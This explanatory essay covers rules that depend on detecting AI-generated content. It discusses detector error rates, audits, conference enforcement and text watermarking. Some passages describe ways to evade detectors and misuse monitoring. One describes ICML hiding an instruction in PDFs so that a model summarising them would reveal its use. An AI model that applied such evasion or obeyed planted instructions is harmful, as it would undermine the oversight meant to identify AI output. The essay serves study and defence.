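# Rules that depend on an AI detector, and what happens when the detector stops working

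## Rules that need a detector, and how a detector's errors are counted

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, universities, legislatures and AI companies have written many rules that treat two similar-looking things differently. A student may hand in an essay she wrote herself, but not one that a language model wrote. A political campaign may broadcast a real recording of its opponent, but not a fabricated one. A customer of an AI company may ask for help breaking into his own network to test it, but not into somebody else's. Whoever enforces such a rule has to work out which case they have, and may not be able to tell from the content alone.

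A detector is any method that sorts cases into the classes a rule names, using either the content itself or a record of how someone used an AI system. A rule is detector-dependent if nobody can enforce it without a detector that is right often enough. How often is enough depends on what happens to the people the detector flags. A detector can be wrong fairly often without much harm if a flag only leads a tutor to reread an essay, but it needs to be right more often if a flag can get a student expelled.

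### Three rules, and a contrast with plagiarism

Under the University of Leicester's *Senate regulation 11*, plagiarism includes handing in material "generated by a platform (for example using artificial intelligence)" without acknowledgement. Penalties rise with the amount of plagiarised material. At about a quarter of the assignment the student loses 10% of the mark, at about 35% the mark falls to zero, and the worst cases can end in expulsion. A marker who suspects AI therefore has to establish both that the student used it and roughly how much of the text it generated. The university decides on the balance of probabilities, so misconduct must be more likely than not.

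Deepfake laws cover synthetic or altered images, audio and video that appear to show a real person or event. The definition in the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* requires a recording realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives' summary of the act, the recording must also show speech or conduct that never happened, and its production must have depended substantially on "technical means rather than impersonation". The election offence also required that someone spread it within 90 days of an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to influence the vote. The timing is easy to check, and the depicted person can testify about consent. Technical means are harder to prove because they concern how someone made the file. New Hampshire's law on AI in political advertising also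 depends on how a recording was made. AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1596 (AI Usage in Political Advertising)*, a copy of the bill in an archive of AI legislation, defines "synthetic media" as a recording that someone has created or intentionally manipulated.

The company rule comes from the *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The policy forbids customers to find or exploit weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's authorization, and expressly allows the same work with authorization. A customer who has authorization and one who doesn't may type identical words. Requests like these, worded the same whether the purpose is legitimate or harmful, are called dual-use requests. Anthropic enforces the policy through what it calls "detection and monitoring", and it may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer it suspects of a violation.

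Universities already had software for catching plagiarism, but AI detectors work differently. Webb-Davies explains in *The Question of AI Detection*, written for Oxford University's AI Competency Centre, that plagiarism software matches a student's words to words that exist somewhere else, while an AI detector makes a statistical guess from patterns in the language. People at a hearing can examine a match. Leicester's markers can attach copies of the original sources, or links to them, so the student can compare the texts and dispute the match. An AI score "points to nothing checkable", according to the *Advisory* (2026) from Mount Royal University in Canada. The university's working group also reports that Washington State University's review board dismissed 33% of its AI cases between 2023 and 2025 because a detector's result was the only evidence.

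AI detectors deal in probabilities, as do the spam filters and medical tests that people routinely rely on. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) accept this comparison in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, but point out that outside a laboratory, nobody can confirm whether a flagged essay came from a machine. They acknowledge that invented references suggest AI use, but such references are misconduct whatever their source, and a panel can check them in a library catalogue, so a rule against them doesn't need an AI detector.

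### Four kinds of evidence

Post-hoc detectors are classifiers that judge a finished text, image or recording with no help from the system that made it. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, describes this as a statistical test. The tester assumes that a person made the item, and rejects that assumption if the item looks too much like machine output. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used a detector to screen every submission to its position-paper track in 2026 and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, without review.

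A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator adds to its output and that a key holder can test for. It needs the cooperation of whoever built the generator, but Tewari notes that the test can stay reliable as the model's prose becomes more like human writing, because the builder deliberately makes the output differ from human text.

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. It usually uses a format called C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. The record can support a claim that a photograph is authentic or that a picture is synthetic. A missing record proves little, since many tools never add one.

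Misuse monitoring is an AI company's automatic screening of requests, outputs and accounts for forbidden uses. It can draw on a history of use, while a post-hoc detector has only one document, but it covers only the company's own systems. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. The company also enforces its terms of service and regional restrictions, so that figure is not a count of harmful requests.

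### Counting the errors

Most detectors produce a score, and someone picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of violations that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other.

Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment fixed the false-positive rate in the usual way. They took 30,925 abstracts that a scientific journal had published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. They then measured how many AI-rewritten abstracts scored above that threshold. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, observe that in everyday use a vendor, an institution or a single user picks the threshold, usually without relating it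 to the rule or to the error that matters most.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random violation above a random innocent case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a fair measure of how well a detector ranks cases, but it is a poor guide to enforcement. If a detector gives its highest scores to 2% of human essays, and ranks every AI essay just below those and above all the other human ones, its AUROC is 0.98. But a university that tolerates only 1% false positives has to set the threshold within that top 2%, where the detector catches no AI essays. Such an extreme case would be rare, but milder versions occur. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, warns that a detector can have a respectable AUROC while catching almost nothing at a low false positive rate.

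The two rates still leave out the thing an accused student cares about, which is the chance that a flag is right. That chance is the predictive value, and it depends on a further quantity, the base rate: the share of all cases that are true violations. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

predictive value = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 90 of those 100 essays and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so 48% of its flags are correct. If 20% are AI-written, it flags 1,800 of those 2,000 essays and 80 of the 8,000 human-written ones, so 96% of its flags are correct.

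| Share of essays that are AI-written | AI essays flagged | AI essays missed | Honest essays flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 90 | 91% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 80 | 96% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 300 | 70 | 97% |

The detector is the same in every row of the table. Bassett and colleagues, who do the same calculation at base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, think that many university staff read a 1% false positive rate as a 99% chance that a flag is right. As cheating becomes more common, the number of honest students accused falls only from 99 to 70, but a panel has more reason to believe each flag. An honest student who is flagged is therefore in the most trouble where cheating is common.

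The threshold matters just as much. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions, of which 1% break its rules, and a detector that catches 80% of violators. At a 1% false positive rate, it flags 160 violators and 198 innocent authors. At a 5% false positive rate, with the detection rate held at 80%, it flags the same 160 violators and 990 innocent authors, so about six in seven of those flagged are innocent.

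An institution rarely knows its base rate. Bassett and colleagues conclude from this that a score can never meet the balance-of-probabilities standard, but their arithmetic doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The detector in the table has a detection rate (*d*) of 90% and a false positive rate (*f*) of 1%, so a flag is more likely right than wrong once more than about 1.1% of essays are AI-written (*f* divided by *d* + *f*). A university might be fairly sure that its share is higher than that without knowing the exact figure. It can also estimate its base rate from the number of flags. With this detector, 189 flags in 10,000 essays imply a base rate of 1%.

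This reasoning depends on the 1% false positive rate being right for these essays. If the rate were actually 1.89%, the same 189 flags could come from a cohort in which nobody used AI. The published rate was also measured on other people's writing. Bassett and colleagues point out that Turnitin, whose software many universities use, tested its detector on 700,000 papers from before 2019. Students may write differently now. An average can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Mount Royal's working group cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English writers and almost none by American eighth-graders. Those detectors are old, but a newer one with a low overall rate could still have the same pattern.

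### How a detector stops working for a rule

Detection can fail a rule in at least five ways. They are separate failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Tewari points out that nothing prevents AI output from coming arbitrarily close to human writing, and a post-hoc detector can use only the difference that remains. People's writing can also become more like AI output. Webb-Davies describes a colleague, a non-native English speaker, who used ChatGPT for two years to learn academic phrasing. A detector scored her earliest essay at 0% AI, but its scores on her own unaided writing then rose until it flagged her. This is one person and one detector, but it shows how the overlap could grow without cheating. If the difference disappears, more training data cannot restore it, but a watermark can add a new one, or the institution can write a rule that does not depend on a text's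 origin.

Evasion is a different problem, because the classes may remain quite distinct for anyone who doesn't try to hide. Mount Royal's working group cites a 2024 study of seven detectors in which light changes, such as added spelling errors and varied sentence lengths, cut Turnitin's accuracy on AI text from 50% to 7.9%. Evasion also affects misuse monitoring, and Anthropic forbids customers to spread malicious activity over several accounts to avoid detection. Enforcers can test detectors against people who are trying to beat them, but they should also check honest work. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applied the same alterations to human and machine texts and ran nine detectors on both. The thresholds flagged about 1% of untouched human documents, as intended, but the alterations caused additional false accusations.

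Sometimes a real case belongs partly to each class. Webb-Davies asks what to call an essay if a student dictated the ideas and an AI tool shaped the sentences, or if the ideas came from AI and the student typed the sentences in her own words. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give an example from peer review. A reviewer who writes her own assessment and has a model correct the English is following most conferences' rules, while one who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot is breaking them, even if he then writes every word of the review himself. A detector of AI text will rate the first review as more likely to be AI-written.

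The definition of AI text can also change the measured error rate. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports high false positive rates for the same company's detector, particularly under definitions that do not depend on who or what generated the text. The institution has to decide what to forbid before anyone can measure how well a detector finds it.

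A detector may also fail to recognize text from the model that somebody used. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models from three companies rewrite scientific abstracts, with no attempt at evasion. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of rewrites by the model just before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. The new rewrites could still be told apart from human abstracts, since a detector trained on them caught 97.4%, but the old detector had learned the wrong differences. Pangram missed 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites but only 6.5% of those by GPT-5, even though the researchers' own detectors did badly on GPT-5 when trained only on its predecessors.

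Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. A set of 23 detectors run side by side, one for each version, flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged 0.8%, but it missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. These figures come from complete rewrites of abstracts from one journal, so they are weak evidence about lightly edited essays and no evidence about images or audio.

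Finally, an enforcer may have a working detector but be unable to use it or prove its result. According to Mount Royal, Dalhousie University holds that Nova Scotia's privacy law and its own data policy bar staff from submitting student work to any AI detection tool, however accurate. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that accuracy is also not enough when a conference gives an author only a score of 0.87, because the score contains no claim that the author could rebut. They propose that the conference set a tolerable error rate in advance, collect disclosures and logs from approved tools, and show the accused what it tested and how often that test is wrong.

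## The case for keeping detectors and stating their error rates

Defenders of AI detectors argue that the best current tools very rarely mistake human writing for a machine's and nearly always catch text copied unaltered from a chatbot. They conclude that an institution can keep using a detector if it knows how often the tool errs and sets its penalties accordingly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, add that earlier independent studies are out of date because they tested tools built on older techniques.

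### How detectors changed after 2023

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023. It recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. At those rates, most flags would be wrong unless more than about 26% of the texts checked were AI-written. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and told users not to base decisions mainly on it. The company withdrew it later that year, citing its "low rate of accuracy" (Times Higher Education, *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*).

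Many other tools of the time measured how predictable a text was to a language model, which gives every possible next word a probability and tends to choose probable ones when it writes. The original GPTZero, a commercial detector, measured how surprising the words were on average and how much that surprise varied across the text. DetectGPT, an academic method, altered parts of a text and checked whether the original was much more probable than the altered versions. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) points out that such tools mistake the Declaration of Independence for machine-written text, because it was in the models' training data and every word of it is therefore predictable to them.

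Emi and Spero work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of another kind. It is a neural network that learns the difference from labelled examples, with no fixed formula for predictability. OpenAI's failed classifier was also a trained network, so training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Emi and Spero credit their data and the way they train on it:

1. They collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including product reviews, books, scientific papers and news.
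2. For each human document in the training set, a language model wrote a twin. The twin of a restaurant review, for example, had the same restaurant, star rating and length. Without this pairing the network might learn to recognise the topics or lengths that chatbots favour. They also stripped out giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".
3. They trained the network on about 360,000 examples. Adding more random examples hardly helped, because most were too easy, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million.
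4. They ran the network over the rest of the human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They wrote a twin for each of these, added the pairs to the training set and trained again, repeating the cycle until the results stopped improving.

The last step cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents that Emi and Spero had kept out of training. The pool contained only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for that step. They think the detector can probably still improve on student writing, which is the kind of text universities most want to check.

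The network scores a long text piece by piece. In the version that NeurIPS (2026) used to screen position papers, Pangram cut each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flagged a window if its score exceeded 0.75. Each paper's overall score was the share of its windows that Pangram flagged.

### Choosing the false positive rate first

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, compared four AI detectors: Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and the open-source network RoBERTa. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, from six kinds of text: news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. Product reviews averaged 80 words and novel excerpts 967. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching passage for every human one.

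With every detector's threshold set at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 0.1%. But Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, and RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human passages.

A score of 0.5 means something different for each detector, so Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. It then adjusts each detector's threshold until the detector stays within the cap on the kind of text the institution checks, and compares how much AI text each detector misses.

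| Highest false positive rate allowed | AI text missed by Pangram | By Originality.ai | By GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero's results show why the order of the decisions matters. Its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, because the human passages it got wrong received very high scores. A university that tolerates a 1% false positive rate could use it and miss few AI-written passages, but one that insists on 0.5% would have to set the threshold so high that the detector catches nothing.

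The table somewhat overstates how well all the detectors perform, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used for scoring. Pangram did almost as well at the fixed threshold of 0.5, so its result doesn't depend on this. The sample is also too small to test a cap as strict as 0.01%, which they tried, since a single error in 1,992 passages is already 0.05%. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews under 50 words, so a cap tested on essays may not hold for short answers. Jabarian and Imas don't expect their rankings to last, and they want routine public audits, like regulators' stress tests of banks, so that users can reset their thresholds.

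### The audits of 2026

Several later tests of unmodified text agree with the Chicago result. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collected 495 passages published before 2022 by 99 established writers, and had three recent models write on similar subjects. Of the 297 passages the models wrote from a simple prompt, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and neither made an error. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no machine text, while an open detector flagged 1,593.

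| Test | Human texts | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged | Originality.ai flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 0.01% | not tested | not tested |

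A detector that makes no mistakes on *n* human texts could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. That limit is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 1.5% for a sample of 200. Larger samples give tighter limits. Nakajima and Mizuno calculate from one error in 5,000 abstracts that Pangram's rate on such text is at most 0.11%.

Most of these texts come from professional writers, scientists or the open web. The closest match to student work is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Both also have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly human, and GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when that label and less confident verdicts counted too. Rates were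 also higher per applicant than per essay, because someone who submits several essays has several chances of a false flag.

Only some detectors perform well. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) tested the five most popular commercial detectors on about 6,000 security papers from before ChatGPT, along with AI-written copies. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and the detectors missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the AI copies. Two of the five did well. Patrick Traynor, who led the work, concludes that such tools are unfit for decisions about people's careers, partly because the detectors failed when a model used fancier vocabulary. Even for ordinary text, the rates varied so much that an institution can't assume one product's error rate applies to another.

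It can't assume that an error rate carries over to a new kind of writing either. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran academic detectors on YouTube and Reddit comments from 2019, when almost nobody posted machine-written comments. They had tuned two of the detectors, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster, to a 1% false positive rate on the data their inventors used. These two flagged 9% to 30% of the comments, with the highest rates on comments about LGBTQ+ people. A third, RADAR, flagged 40% to 73%. They then retrained RAIDAR on its own mistakes, much as Pangram does, but its false positive rate on comments from CNN's channel fell only from 13.9% to 11%. They didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, so their results don't contradict the table above, but they show that a published false positive rate of 1% can become 15% on informal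 writing.

Even Pangram misses a lot of some kinds of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, it caught only 71% of the machine text in languages other than English. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment with rewritten abstracts, it missed between 26.5% and 45.2%, depending on the scientific field. An institution with such a detector will miss many violators, but it can still have good reason to trust the flags it gets.

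### Who runs the tests

Critics object that vendors run or help with many of these tests. Emi and Spero tested their own employer's product and reported poor results for its competitors. In their 2024 benchmark, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.2% of human documents, compared with 0.1% in the Chicago test and 3.8% in Epoch AI's. The tests used different versions and texts, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but it shows how much the result can depend on the tester's choices.

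The defenders can cite Jabarian and Imas, who were funded by their university and a Google research programme and declare no conflicts of interest. They can also cite a critic. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged none of its unedited abstracts from 2013–15, although it flagged 64% after a light AI edit. Anyone with enough old documents can repeat this kind of test. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, cites a blogger who ran 150 pre-2024 articles from the *Pan African Review* through Pangram and found that it flagged none.

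Whitcomb discusses the problem that Pangram may have trained on those same old articles, labelled as human, and so may simply recognise them. The admissions essays are better evidence here because applicants don't usually publish them. Emi and Spero also kept 4 million documents out of training to measure false positives, though outsiders can't check this.

### A flag that nobody can check

Even an honest audit of a detector gives only its average error rate. In October 2026 a writer accused the winner of the Caine Prize, an award for African short stories, of using a language model. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) used the dispute to explain how little a detector's benchmark accuracy settles about a particular text.

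deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes what this is like for the accused. A reader ran a section of about 300 words from one of his old essays through Pangram, which rated it 100% AI-written with high confidence. deBoer says that he wrote every word. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence, and it cleared the disputed section too once he had cut it into smaller pieces.

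The windows probably explain part of this, since the same sentences fall into different windows when someone submits them alone. NeurIPS found a similar effect: 28.2% of its submissions scored 100% with the standard windows, but only 2.2% did with windows of about 100 words. The case also shows how an accuser can unintentionally get a false positive from a detector with a low error rate. The audits measured error rates when each text was submitted once. Someone who tests one suspicious paragraph after another gets many chances at a false positive, and may report only the paragraph that was flagged.

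Defenders answer that an institution can get a second opinion. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who use AI heavily judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models can now do the job too, with near-zero false positive rates on 9,687 human documents. One of them, Sol, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only 0.01% of those texts. In practice the same unusual prose may fool both, so the gain is smaller. Agreement among readers and detectors makes a flag more credible, but it still doesn't give the accused any evidence to rebut.

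### Matching the penalty to the evidence

If nobody can confirm a flag, the institution has to decide how much weight to give it. Three leading machine-learning conferences made different choices about this in 2026.

ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it. In November 2025, its organisers announced that they would use detectors only to sort papers for closer reading, and would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. According to its later retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 peer reviews. When both rated a review as entirely AI-written, ICLR emailed the area chair, the researcher overseeing that paper's reviews. Area chairs treated the flag as one sign of poor quality among others, and reviewers they repeatedly rated poorly will lose their place in the reviewer pool.

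Many mistakes would do little harm in this use. If people had written all 76,139 reviews, a false positive rate of 1% would lead to about 760 mistaken emails, each prompting an area chair to look more closely at a review she had to read anyway. By comparison, Pangram, in its own analysis, rated 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated.

ICML punished people, so it wanted much stronger evidence. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of its reviewers had agreed to use no language model at all. To check on them, the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF instead of using a general text detector. The instruction, visible to a language model but not to a human reader, was to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing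 any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer had only noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

The organisers found 795 reviews by 506 people who had broken their promise, and rejected 497 papers that 398 of those people had submitted. They put the chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review at 1 in 10,000. By comparison, a detector with Pangram's 0.02% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 15 reviews in a pool of 75,000. The method that gave ICML this certainty also missed people. Anyone who knew of the trick could avoid it, and it was public for nearly the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the trick may have caught only the most careless, who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer.

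NeurIPS did let a text detector decide in its position-paper track. It had told authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Its chairs first ran Pangram on 159 papers from 2022, and all scored below 50%. They then switched to the shorter windows, although at a cut-off of 90% these caught only 7 of 10 papers that ChatGPT had written as a test. The chairs rejected 178 papers without an ordinary right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%, 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with other suspect submissions, and 22 scored at least 50% and had authors who had denied using AI or declared nothing. A further 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could appeal by producing a version history from before and after the use of AI.

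These precautions support the claim that AI wrote much of the text more strongly than the claim that each author broke the rule. The chairs tested Pangram on permitted kinds of editing with only 10 samples, and they concede that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly often look the same as those who break the policy. An author with a false score above 90% also had less chance to prove it wrong than one with a false score of 85%. A rejected author can still send the paper to another conference.

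An expelled student has no such second chance. A university that checks 100,000 honest essays a year with a detector whose false positive rate is 0.02% will flag about 20 of them. If a panel treats each flag as proof, it will punish the innocent students who wrote those essays. Emi and Spero "strongly discourage" using their detector as the sole arbiter of academic integrity.

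## The case for making AI systems mark their output

ICML's hidden phrases had an advantage over detectors that judge style because the organisers could calculate in advance how often the phrases would wrongly flag an honest reviewer. Supporters of marking want AI companies to build something similar into all their output. The differences between AI and human writing that a style detector relies on can change with every new model, but the company that runs the model can add a difference that people don't produce by accident. The company also has to do this only once for all its users, while every school and newspaper would otherwise need its own detector.

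Goedecke, a software engineer, describes a crude way to mark AI output. A program could replace every third space with a space character of a slightly different width. Readers wouldn't notice, human text would almost never contain the pattern, and software could easily find it. But anyone who knew about it could remove it with a single search-and-replace. The watermarks that AI companies now use are harder to remove because they are built into the choice of words.

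### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces the current methods to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI. They all keep the model's probabilities and change only the source of the randomness. Aaronson's version is the easiest to follow with numbers:

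1. The model gives every possible next word a probability. After "The weather today was cold and", it might give "grey" 50%, "overcast" 30% and "windy" 20%. Normally a random draw decides between them.
2. The watermarking program replaces the draw. From a secret key and the few words that came before, it computes a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The numbers look random, but anyone with the key can compute them again. Say they are 0.42 for "grey", 0.85 for "overcast" and 0.30 for "windy".
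3. The program raises each number to the power of 1 divided by the word's probability, and picks the word with the largest result. Here the results are 0.18, 0.58 and 0.002, so the model writes "overcast". After other words the numbers are different, and over many sentences "grey" still wins half the time.
4. The detector needs only the text and the key. It recomputes the number *r* for each word that actually appears and gives the word a score of −ln(1 − *r*). "Overcast" scores 1.90.
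5. The detector adds up the scores. Words that somebody chose without the key score 1 on average, because their numbers are random. Watermarked words score more, because the program favoured high numbers.

One high score doesn't show that text is watermarked, since a person could easily have written "overcast" too. In a simplified case where every word is a choice between two equally likely candidates, watermarked words score 1.5 on average, and the gap between the total scores of marked and unmarked text grows with length faster than the random variation does.

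| Words | Average total, unmarked text | Average total, marked text | Threshold for 1% false positives | Marked texts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 38 | 44% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 125 | 99% |
| 300 | 300 | 450 | 342 | over 99.99% |

With 300 such words, the threshold could rise to about 390. Only one unmarked text in a million would exceed it, and the detector would still find about 99.9% of marked texts.

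The strongest argument for watermarks is that anyone who knows the method can calculate the false positive rate. For a detector like Pangram, auditors have to measure the rate on old documents, and it may be different for another kind of writer. The numbers in a watermark's key have nothing to do with style, so a non-native speaker who writes stiff academic English is no more likely to match them than a novelist is. The calculation does assume that the writer isn't quoting marked text and that the detector counts repeated phrases only once.

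*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, objects that a watermark will sometimes make the model choose a less precise word. Some earlier schemes do raise the probability of certain words, but those in Aaronson's family leave the probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys. Anthropic cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's answers and found no statistically significant change in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

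Aaronson's method has a different drawback, which is that the same prompt can produce the same answer every time, because the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word. OpenAI's method, textGrain, leaves some of the choice to chance. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report, gives a simplified example in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (Fan, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys the two words remain equally likely, but someone who knows which key the company used can look for the words that key made more likely. OpenAI limits how much of the randomness in the model's word choice the key can remove.

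That limit may make the mark harder to detect after editing. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that heavy editing defeats textGrain sooner than Aaronson's method. They consider a text of *n* tokens in which a share *n*<sup>−*p*</sup> of positions still carry the mark after editing, and the model picks something other than its most likely word with probability of about *n*<sup>−*q*</sup>. As texts get longer, a detector can find Aaronson's mark if 2*p* + *q* is less than 1. It can find textGrain's only if *p* + *q* is less than ½, which is a stricter condition whenever *q* is above zero. For a 10,000-token text in which the most likely word usually has a 90% chance, the formulas imply that about 3% of positions must keep the mark for Aaronson's method and about 10% for textGrain. These figures are rough, because the theorem ignores constant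 factors. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a scheme that uses up as little of the model's randomness as textGrain does, and a detector can find its mark in a case where textGrain's is undetectable, so the loss is not an unavoidable result of keeping some randomness.

### Where a watermark has little to work with

A watermark can be added only where the model has a choice of words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence gives the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work as *Principia* and needs one more word. Only "Mathematica" is right, so the key can't influence the choice. Computer code also leaves fewer free choices than an essay, although the comments inside it can carry a mark. If a user asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, only those few corrections can carry the mark.

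In the example above, where two candidates were equally likely, the detector needs about 30 words to have a 50% chance of finding the mark at a 1% false positive rate. If one candidate has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it needs about 2,400 words. This method may therefore be unable to mark a short factual answer, even if a machine wrote all of it.

Part of this problem may be avoidable. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) finds that a tightly constrained task can still allow many acceptable sentences, even when each word is fairly predictable. The model can generate several complete versions and keep one that carries the mark. In Fan's interview, Li also names marks based on meaning as a direction for future work, along with combining watermarks with statistical signs of AI writing. He expects practical difficulties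 with both.

### Signed records, and how files lose them

Under the C2PA standard, the program that makes an image, recording or document writes a short statement of which tool produced it and when, attaches a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the two together with a private key. A viewer can then check the signature and recompute the fingerprint, which won't match if someone has altered the content since. Unlike watermark detection, this check gives a yes-or-no answer without estimating a probability.

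A valid signature identifies who made the statement but doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, says people have already hacked C2PA in expensive phones.

The more common problem is that the record disappears. OpenAI says this can happen when someone strips the metadata, when a website discards it during upload, or when a user changes the file's format, resizes the picture or takes a screenshot. None of this requires an intention to deceive. OpenAI therefore also adds an invisible watermark to its images using Google's SynthID, which it says may still identify an image when the metadata is gone.

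Ordinary text has nowhere to attach a C2PA record, so a passage copied from a chatbot can carry only a watermark. Fan points out that metadata, such as a C2PA record, survives if an editor rewrites the text inside a file but is easily lost when someone copies or converts the file. A text watermark survives copying but not rewriting.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The methods must be effective, robust, reliable and able to work together, but only as far as this is "technically feasible", taking costs and the state of the art into account. The article sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider whose watermark fails on short or paraphrased text can argue that nobody can do better. The duty also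 doesn't cover standard editing help, or changes that leave the user's material substantially as it was.

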